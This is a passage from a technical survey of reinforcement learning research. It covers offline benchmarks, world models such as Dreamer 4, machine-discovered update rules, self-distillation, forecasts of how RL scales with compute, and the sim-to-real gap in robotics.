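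The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm wins. The researchers drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. About 24% of the subsets with 10 or 12 datasets had a different winner from the full collection, by both the IQM and the optimality gap. The share fell to 15% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. The researchers also searched for subsets that favoured particular algorithms and, for each of three algorithms, found small subsets where it came clearly first.

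Rankings also carried over poorly between datasets recorded from different sources, such as people, scripts and trained agents. Omi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly reversed ones. The average τ was 0.17 between sources, compared with about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes.

Imitation did surprisingly well. ACT, which learns to copy short sequences of actions, came first overall on continuous control. The best method on Atari copied only the better examples of recorded play. These results apply only to offline learning, where a new method should have to beat well-tuned imitation to count as an advance.

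### Learned world models

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, presented Dreamer 4, the latest world-model agent in Google DeepMind's Dreamer line. It trains in three phases:

1. The world model learns from recorded video to predict the next frame, given the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learns to imitate the recorded players on a set of named tasks, and to predict which situations earn a reward.
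3. Starting from recorded moments, the policy acts inside the world model, which generates the frames that follow. Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to more predicted reward, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behaviour.

Dreamer 4 was tested on finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft after learning only from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the pickaxe in 11%. Earlier agents had found diamonds by practising in the real game, so Dreamer 4's advance was learning to do so from recordings alone.

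The most informative baseline was Dreamer 4 before the third phase. Practice inside the world model raised its success rates, most of all on the harder items, and helped it reach the items faster. Both versions had the same data and world model, but the full agent also had more training.

World models can also learn from video without recorded actions, which is far more plentiful than video with them. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model's predictions still showed most of the improvement that came from supplying them all. When the model had actions from only one of Minecraft's three dimensions, it still predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well.

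The main weakness of world models is errors in the simulated world. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A policy can learn to rely on such errors, which may be why most policies trained inside frozen models of Pong did so badly in the real game. Peng and colleagues add that existing world models generalise poorly between similar scenes, and that a change of colour or texture can cause errors.

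### Update rules discovered by machine

DQN and PPO use formulas written by people to update a network from experience. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, which replaces the formula with a second neural network that learns how to train the first.

Many agents play different games at once. Each has a policy and makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The teaching network reads each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then sets targets for its policy and predictions. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its policy and predictions closer to those targets. The system then measures how much reward the updated agents earn and calculates how to change the teaching network so that its next targets would lead to more reward. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the teaching network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

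The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games, and DeepMind tested it on Procgen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. A second version, Disco103, was also trained on those two sets, and DeepMind tested it on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beats leading methods or is competitive with them on several benchmarks, and that it improves when the training games are more varied. They call the tests zero-shot because the learning rule doesn't change, but the new agents still learn from experience in each new game.

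*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) independently tested Disco103 on six tasks, training five small agents per task for 4 million steps each. The table gives average scores (higher is better).

| Task | Used to discover Disco103? | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | No | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | No | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | Yes | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | Yes | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | Yes | 874 | 409 |
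| Seaquest | Yes | 441 | 389 |

DQN won four of the six tasks, including both from outside the discovery set. The test was hard for Disco103, which DeepMind had developed with larger networks, image inputs and much longer training. Here the Atari agents received the console's memory as input instead of the screen. Gaspard also sampled Disco103's actions from its policy but always took DQN's best action, which may have favoured DQN. Even so, a rule meant to replace hand-written algorithms should ideally work in small experiments too.

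Discovering a rule also takes a lot of computation. According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores. Someone who downloads the finished rule can ignore that computation, but a comparison of automated discovery with human design has to include it. Gaspard's own attempt used sixteen randomly generated games and about 616 GPU-hours. On all six tasks, training with the resulting rule worked better than training with its untrained version but worse than DQN.

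In a second outside test, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents in teams, so each agent's partner was learning too. They compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. On a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 overtook it when training lasted eight times as long.

The choice of partner mattered even more in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, whom they kept blocking. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li also found that a team's score can rise while one of its agents gets worse. In the shorter navigation runs, the score of Disco103's team rose by 1.07, but the gain came from the partner's learning. When they paired the main agent with the untrained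 partner, it did slightly worse than at the start.

There is still little evidence on how rival ways of discovering such rules compare. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation is meant to move what a model has learned in its context window into its weights. Suppose a model has spent a week working on a company's software and has learned that the usual test command, `pytest`, doesn't work there. The teacher is the model with that week's work in its context, and the student is the same model without it.

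In the on-policy version, the student attempts a task and the teacher assigns its own probability to each token the student wrote. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities, commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gives `pytest` a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 4%, that token contributes ln(0.80/0.04), or about 3.0. Tokens to which both give the same probability contribute nothing, so the update concentrates on what the week of work changed, and the student doesn't have to memorise a transcript.

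This method needs no automatic check of the final result, and it provides a signal at every token, not just one reward at the end. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it should also forget less than if it imitated attempts from another source, for the reasons given in *RL's Razor*.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of self-distillation in which the teacher has expert demonstrations in its context. Their models learned new tasks more accurately and forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. One model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. These results are good evidence that self-distillation improves on supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show that it beats reinforcement learning where a reliable reward exists.

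The student can learn only what the teacher worked out from its context, and may also learn its wrong conclusions. The teacher's feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would not have taken. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

### Training across a sequence of tasks

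Another approach keeps reinforcement learning but changes what counts as an episode. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on several tasks in a row in the same environment. After each task, the model writes a note about the environment that it can read during the next task. DeepMind's AdA learned in a similar way, over repeated attempts at one task.

One of the training games is a grid with holes, where the buttons A, B, C and D move the player in four directions. Each environment assigns the directions at random, so a player may fall into a hole before finding out which button does what. A useful note records what each button does.

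The algorithm scores each attempt by averaging its reward with the rewards of the tasks that follow. If a model fails two tasks and then solves two, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the first attempt scores 0.5. It gets this credit because what the model learned from it may have helped later. The algorithm compares each score with those of other attempts at the same position in the sequence, so it can reward useful exploration and good notes.

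After this training, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, rose from 18% to 45% on the first task in a sequence and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The larger improvement on the fourth task is consistent with the model having learned to use its experience. The model also did better on larger grids and on sequences of eight tasks.

Transfer to other kinds of environment is less certain. Training on the grid game improved scores on simulated computer-terminal tasks, but the model did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the tasks had little to do with one another.

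They also trained a model with 27 billion weights on three kinds of simulated science and engineering problem. It clearly beat the newer Qwen3.8-27B and roughly matched the flagship Qwen3.8-Max. But they had built the simulated environments and trained their model on them. The models it was compared with were general-purpose and ran with reasoning off or at low effort. Once deployed, the trained model stores new knowledge in notes, so its weights no longer change.

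### Do agents need to keep learning after release?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that agents must learn continually from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always an approximation that needs updating, however much the agent has already trained. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

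The usual objection to networks that keep learning is that they overwrite what they knew. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets little-used parts of a network. That method was designed mainly to keep networks able to learn new things, so it doesn't by itself show that they would retain old ones. Oak Lab has not yet achieved its target of a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

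The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), but gives present methods a larger role. He thinks reinforcement learning has made models competent enough to start gaining experience at work. In his view, the most valuable information then comes from deployment, such as how an organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. Current systems mostly discard these lessons, and Patel argues that models need to incorporate them into their weights.

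One reason is memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes for one user. Newer designs need less, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. Ordinary weight updates are a harder problem because they need much more data than one user's work supplies. Cursor's code-completion model does learn from its users, but it makes the same kind of prediction over 400 million times a day.

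Patel suggests self-distillation as one solution. A more speculative one is "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them, much as Dreamer 4 practises in its world model.

Supporters of scaling answer that models can learn well enough without changing their weights, an argument Patel sets out but rejects. On this view, training may be hugely inefficient, but the expense is spread over billions of sessions, and users care about how quickly a model learns within a session. If context windows grow enough to hold six months of work, the model could learn a job much as a new employee does.

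In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends existing tools against an earlier Patel essay. Patel had complained that a model learns an author's preferences while they write together and loses them when the session ends. Mowshowitz calls this a "Skill Issue" and argues that Patel's efforts were "nothing compared to the amount of work that could be done" with those tools. Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* goes further and argues that deep learning has begun to look like the final AI paradigm. Branwen would keep neural networks and scale them up, but proposes a different training schedule for very large models.

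Results from 2026 support the scaling side more than Patel's argument suggests, because leading models began to improve with practice on EBR-bench while their weights stayed fixed. However, ten playthroughs of the benchmark's board game are much less to remember than six months in a job. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same months of work, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, and compare them on later tasks at equal cost.

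### Will robots follow language models?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) expects robotics to repeat the history of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Language models trained only to imitate text tended to guess confidently, because a guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, made them more reliable. Vedder thinks robots are still in the imitation stage and have similar reliability problems, and that people can't fix these by correcting the robot on every new task.

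Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional simulator, training the robot there by reinforcement learning, and returning it to the real world. This conflicts with Sutton and Javed's view that no simulator can be rich enough. It also assumes that a conventional simulator will work better than a learned world model, although Dreamer 4's developers trained such a model on robot data and found that people could use it to steer a simulated arm through simple tasks.

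The evidence is stronger for the first half of the forecast. Vedder points out that GPT-6 Astra, whose pretraining included first-person video and recordings of remotely operated robots, can control robots on basic tasks without further training. The second half relies on an analogy with mathematics and programming, where a computer can run an exact copy of the task. A simulation of a hand gripping a wet glass is only approximate, so differences between simulation and reality could limit what the robot learns.

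### Which successors have won on other people's tasks?

DiscoRL has the clearest win over a tuned baseline on tasks its developers didn't choose. Luo and Li chose the team tasks and tried nine combinations of learning rate and exploration settings to check that poor tuning didn't explain their findings. Disco103 beat MAPPO by a small margin in the longer navigation runs, and also beat it with unfamiliar partners in a single Overcooked kitchen layout. However, DQN beat Disco103 on most of Gaspard's tasks.

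World models have beaten other methods on sample efficiency in comparisons run by outside researchers, as TD-MPC did in Tanaka and Mahmood's tests. But those tests weren't fully independent, because they used the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark on which developers of world models have long tested their agents. Dreamer 4's success at collecting diamonds in Minecraft, the gains from self-distillation and the results of training across task sequences all come from tests that the methods' own developers set up.

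## Predicting what more training compute will buy

A comparison of two methods covers only the budgets that the researchers tried. A developer deciding whether to pay for ten times as much training needs to predict how the learning curve will continue. The usual approach is to fit a formula to the existing part of the curve and extend it. This has worked well for modest extensions, but over longer ones the forecast depends largely on the choice of formula.

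### Several curves through the same points

The forecaster sets some problems aside before training starts. At regular intervals during the run, they record the model's average score on these problems and the compute used so far. They drop the earliest measurements, because scores often jump or stall at the start in ways that have little to do with later progress. They then fit a curve to the scores from the next part of the run, use it to predict the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual scores. A good fit alone is weak evidence that the curve will predict well, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can match almost any smooth rise.

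One common choice is a saturating curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the score after compute C, and R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

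The main alternative is the log-linear curve,

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref),

where R_ref is the score at some reference compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. It has no ceiling.

Suppose a model starts at R₀ = 0.30, and its true curve has a ceiling of A = 0.70, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. It scores 0.43 after 500 GPU-hours, 0.50 after 1,000 and 0.57 after 2,000. A log-linear curve that gains 0.067 with each doubling of compute fits all three points. A saturating curve with a ceiling of 1.00 (B = 0.7, C_mid = 3,900) also comes within about half a percentage point of each.

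| GPU-hours | Saturating, ceiling 0.70 | Log-linear | Saturating, ceiling 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The first three measurements aren't enough to determine whether the model will fail 30% of the problems at 100,000 GPU-hours or about 6%. Doubling the run to 4,000 GPU-hours would hardly help, because the three curves predict scores of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.65 there, and with one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, chance can shift a score by 0.01 or 0.02. The log-linear curve can only describe part of a run, because it reaches 1.0 at about 180,000 GPU-hours and predicts impossible scores after that.

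Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained chess models of several sizes, but only the runs with their 20-million-weight model provided enough data to determine a saturating curve. For the rest they used the log-linear curve, which approximates the S-shaped curve while it is still climbing.

### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

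*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of such forecasts on language models. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and most of them trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers sampled 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out from the same collection.

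They ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems in most runs. To fit the rest, they tried every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 midpoints, and kept the pair with the smallest squared error.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A saturating curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645 and closely matched the second half. The researchers also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data and got a ceiling of 1.0. When they dropped the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the saturating curve's stayed at 0.645. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most ±0.015, so they treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

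This test was easier than the number of GPU-hours suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half could add at most about three percentage points. The same is true of their other forecasts. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, a range over which the model went from about 90% of its gain to 98%. A developer can use such a forecast to decide when to stop a run, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the ceiling while the scores were still rising steeply.

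The forecasts also worked only for stable training. When Khatri and colleagues reproduced DeepSeek's method, GRPO, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. In their experience, training usually broke down once 10–15% of responses were cut off this way. Tracking the share of unfinished responses would have given a warning that a curve fitted to the earlier scores would not.

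A forecast that is accurate for the held-out problems can be poor for outside benchmarks. In runs with small batches (few responses used for each update), scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

A developer can use the fitted curves to compare training methods as well as to forecast a single run. A change that lowers C_mid or raises B gets the model to the same score sooner. A change that raises A matters more in a long training run, even if the model improves more slowly at first. The table gives the fitted values for ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues' final recipe) and some variants.

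| Version | Half the gain by (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights, batch of 768 | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Large batches and long responses took over four times as long to reach half their gain but ended with better performance. A developer who compared batch sizes after 2,000 GPU-hours would probably have picked the wrong one. Scout had the highest ceiling and surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

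The researchers also tested technical changes to a basic recipe, one at a time. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also raised it by a large margin. Khatri and colleagues conclude that most other choices, such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards, mainly affect speed.

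Which choices affect the ceiling and which affect only speed depends on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, every version had about the same ceiling, including those without the better precision or the new loss function. The paper is also inconsistent about the choice of how to overlap generating responses with updating the weights. The abstract lists it among the choices that affect only speed, but an appendix names it as one of the few that move the ceiling. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model, dataset and recipe, and a better recipe may exceed it.

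### Predicting scores on other benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues, whose Qwen model lost some skills while learning mathematics, tried to predict scores on public benchmarks, including some outside the training subjects. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, one on mathematics alone and one with programming problems added. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

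Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and saturating curves were often almost identical. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run flattened. On the mixed run, the saturating curve fitted better for two mathematics tests (MATH500 and AIME) and a planning test (ACPBench), and the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated the scores. The same model therefore followed different curves depending on its training data, and the steps used for fitting gave little indication of which curve it would follow.

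Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but brittle for programming and planning. Some of the fitted ceilings are clearly not real limits, as the table shows. Cheng and colleagues fitted each curve twice, once measuring compute in GPU-hours and once in training steps.

| Run and benchmark | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
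| Mathematics only, MATH500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics only, LiveCodeBench | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mixed, AIME 2024 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Mixed, LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 |
| Mixed, ACPBench | 0.762 | 0.740 |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed run had reached 36.7% by step 200. One fit therefore implies that the model had almost finished improving, and the other that it had nearly 12 points to go, although both use the same scores and differ only in the unit of compute. A ceiling of 1.000 is the highest the procedure allows, and usually means that the data flatten too little to locate a ceiling. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted halfway point was over a million GPU-hours.

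Cheng and colleagues also suggest why such different formulas fit equally well. In their mathematical model of training, the score rises because the language model chooses a valid strategy more often. Both curves approximate this rise, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the range covered. In one example, where the chance of a valid strategy goes from 65% to 95%, the error is at most 4.9 percentage points for the saturating curve and 1.75 for the log-linear one. In other examples the saturating curve has the smaller error. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a language model that no longer improves at carrying out its strategies, so it does not justify trusting either formula over a hundredfold increase in compute.

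### Scaling laws for game agents

Games pose a different obstacle because the score can be an uneven measure of skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game from the Procgen set, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. There is therefore no reason to expect the average score to rise smoothly with compute.

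They solved this by measuring performance in units of compute. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶. On this scale, progress followed power laws in network size and the amount of play, in three Procgen games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. The power laws fit well only after the researchers excluded data from the first part of training.

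This scale helped them work out how large a network to train on a given compute budget, but it couldn't predict a score that no agent had reached, because it assigns no value to such a score. CoinRun was an exception, since each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes itself followed a power law. On the easy setting, ten times as much compute divided that ratio by about 2.5, which would take an agent from failing 10% of levels to failing about 4%.

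Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used Elo ratings instead, the system that ranks chess players. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. The researchers fitted a log-linear curve to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size wins roughly 80% of the levels.

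With ten times the compute of the largest fitted runs, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points, too high in StarPilot and too low in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, the predictions were too high in both games by about 80 Elo points, equivalent to 11 percentage points of win rate. Performance may be approaching a ceiling. The largest runs also used only the network size that the researchers' formula recommended, and another size might have done better. Forecasts of the average score were much worse than forecasts of Elo.

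Elo predicts how often the larger agent will win but not by how much, so it is less useful when points represent a real quantity, such as money earned or parts assembled.

Zheng and colleagues also found a stretch of Craftax training in which a small network overtook a larger one and then fell behind again. Agents first learned to fight, then learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to. The researchers suggest that swapping one skill for another takes less capacity than adding one, so the small network had an advantage because it could play more games on the same budget. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every environment.

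### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into training a leading commercial model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord tried to work out the returns to compute from charts published by OpenAI. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute, which is the compute the model uses to answer each question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes seem to cover a hundredfold range.

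Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line was about half as steep, so matching the gain from a 100-fold rise in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold rise in training compute. The quoted scores alone imply a factor closer to 4,000, but a later OpenAI chart supports the larger figure, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3.

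Ord argues that these poor returns didn't matter at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. If it goes from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, the total rises only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected that other companies were close to it and might manage one more tenfold increase, after which they would reach "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

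This part of the argument is simple arithmetic and holds whatever the exact slope, as long as each gain requires multiplying the compute again. Ord's estimate that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning is less certain. It combines the slope from the charts with outside estimates that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much inference, and small errors in these inputs change the result a lot. If the training line were two-thirds as steep as the inference line instead of half, the estimate would fall from a million to about 32,000.

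Training and inference are also not simple substitutes. Ord himself says the main benefit of reinforcement learning was that it let models make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one example. Without that training, a model may stop improving long before it has used 100 times as many tokens. An exchange rate between training and inference therefore makes sense only for tasks where both still help.

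### How much a model learns from one attempt

Ord connects the poor returns to how little information a reward contains. If a model solves a problem with probability p, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, and 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, which makes at most 0.0001 bits per token. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training under reinforcement learning.

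This explains why reinforcement learning needs so much compute, but not why its line was less steep. If every unit of compute yielded a thousandth as much information, the curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. For the slope to fall, the information per unit of compute has to keep shrinking as training continues.

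Longer responses could have this effect. In DeepSeek's run, the average response length grew roughly in line with the number of updates, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long. If progress depended on the logarithm of the number of attempts, this alone would halve the slope.

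On this explanation, the slope depends on how developers set up reinforcement learning. They can limit the length of responses and choose problems that the model solves about half the time. ScaleRL partly does both, by interrupting very long reasoning and dropping a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. Rewards for partial progress would also provide more information per attempt.

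### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure because the evidence is a few points on charts without numbers. It also expects the slope to have improved since o1 and o3. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but they show how much the slope can depend on the method. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

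Epoch AI also disputes Ord's concern that users will have to pay for long reasoning every time they use a model. The price of any given level of ability falls quickly, as smaller models catch up and reasoning gets shorter. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five to ten times a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

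Falling prices are good evidence against the claim that high costs will last, but they don't change the slope. The newest abilities will still be expensive when they first appear, and anyone who needs the best model will keep paying for long reasoning. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

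### What 2026 added

Meta published training curves for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Cheng and colleagues report that the model's scores on its training problems rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. This is evidence that steady returns continue in a large commercial run. However, Ord and Epoch AI both expect a log-linear rise over some range and disagree about how steep it is. Scores on training problems can also keep rising after progress on new problems has slowed.

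Leading models improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 and other tests in the year after Ord wrote, so progress continued even if cheap scaling had ended. These results can't show how much of the gain came from more reinforcement learning, because developers also changed their pretraining, training methods and use of inference.

Shen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on what determines the slope. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained a selection of them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Their formula for the resulting score is

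R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

L is the pretrained model's error in predicting human moves, N is its number of weights, T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at the reference compute C_ref, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with a lower pretraining error scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation was almost perfect (0.99) at the largest budgets. More pretraining also made the reinforcement learning curve steeper, while the number of weights had a smaller effect. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. If this holds for much larger models, a slope measured on o1 and o3 will underestimate the returns for a model with better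 pretraining.

The results also suggest that, for success at the first attempt, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning should grow as total compute grows. For the 20-million-weight chess model, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning helped the larger ones very little, and using the same compute for pretraining often helped more.

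Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate the best split for budgets of up to 10²¹ operations. Ord estimates that pretraining a frontier model takes about 10²⁵ operations. Applying the chess results to a frontier budget would mean extrapolating them 10,000-fold. The Elo forecasts by Zheng and colleagues were already noticeably too high after a hundredfold extrapolation.

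## Judging performance in practical use

Someone who wants to use a benchmark score to predict performance on real work should check four things: whether a program can verify success, whether developers can reset the task and repeat it many times during training, how the real setting differs from the training one, and whether the model passed by cheating. The first two largely determine how good training can make a model at a kind of work, and the last two determine how far to discount its existing score.

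### The sim-to-real gap in robotics

The robotics company Figure used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk, collecting years' worth of experience in a few hours. Figure said that the policy then worked on the physical robot "with no tweaks or changes" (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). This is the company's own description and doesn't include a success rate, but if it is accurate, the sim-to-real gap for walking was close to zero.

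In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a rig on which an agent plays Atari games on a separate computer, watching through a camera and acting through a hardware keyboard. When an agent trained in simulation moved to the rig, its score fell by 1,160% of the human level. The fall can exceed 100% because it is measured relative to the human score, which the agent must have beaten many times over in simulation. The likely causes are noise in the camera image and delays in the physical equipment. A DQN agent trained on the rig for 10 million steps reached about 49% of human level, so the games were still playable on the equipment.

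Developers can narrow the gap by randomising the simulator. Suppose a robot arm gives a block one push and lets it slide to a target 30 cm away. The block travels

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed when the arm lets go, μ is the friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If friction in the simulator is always 0.4, the policy learns to release the block at about 1.5 metres per second. On a real table with a friction of 0.5, the same push carries the block only 24 cm.

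If the simulator instead draws a new friction between 0.3 and 0.6 for every episode, the old push would send the block anywhere from 20 to 40 cm, so no single speed works. To earn the reward reliably, the policy has to push gently, observe how far the block slides and adjust the next push. This strategy should also work on the real table, because its friction of 0.5 is within that range. Developers can randomise weights, motor delays and lighting in the same way.

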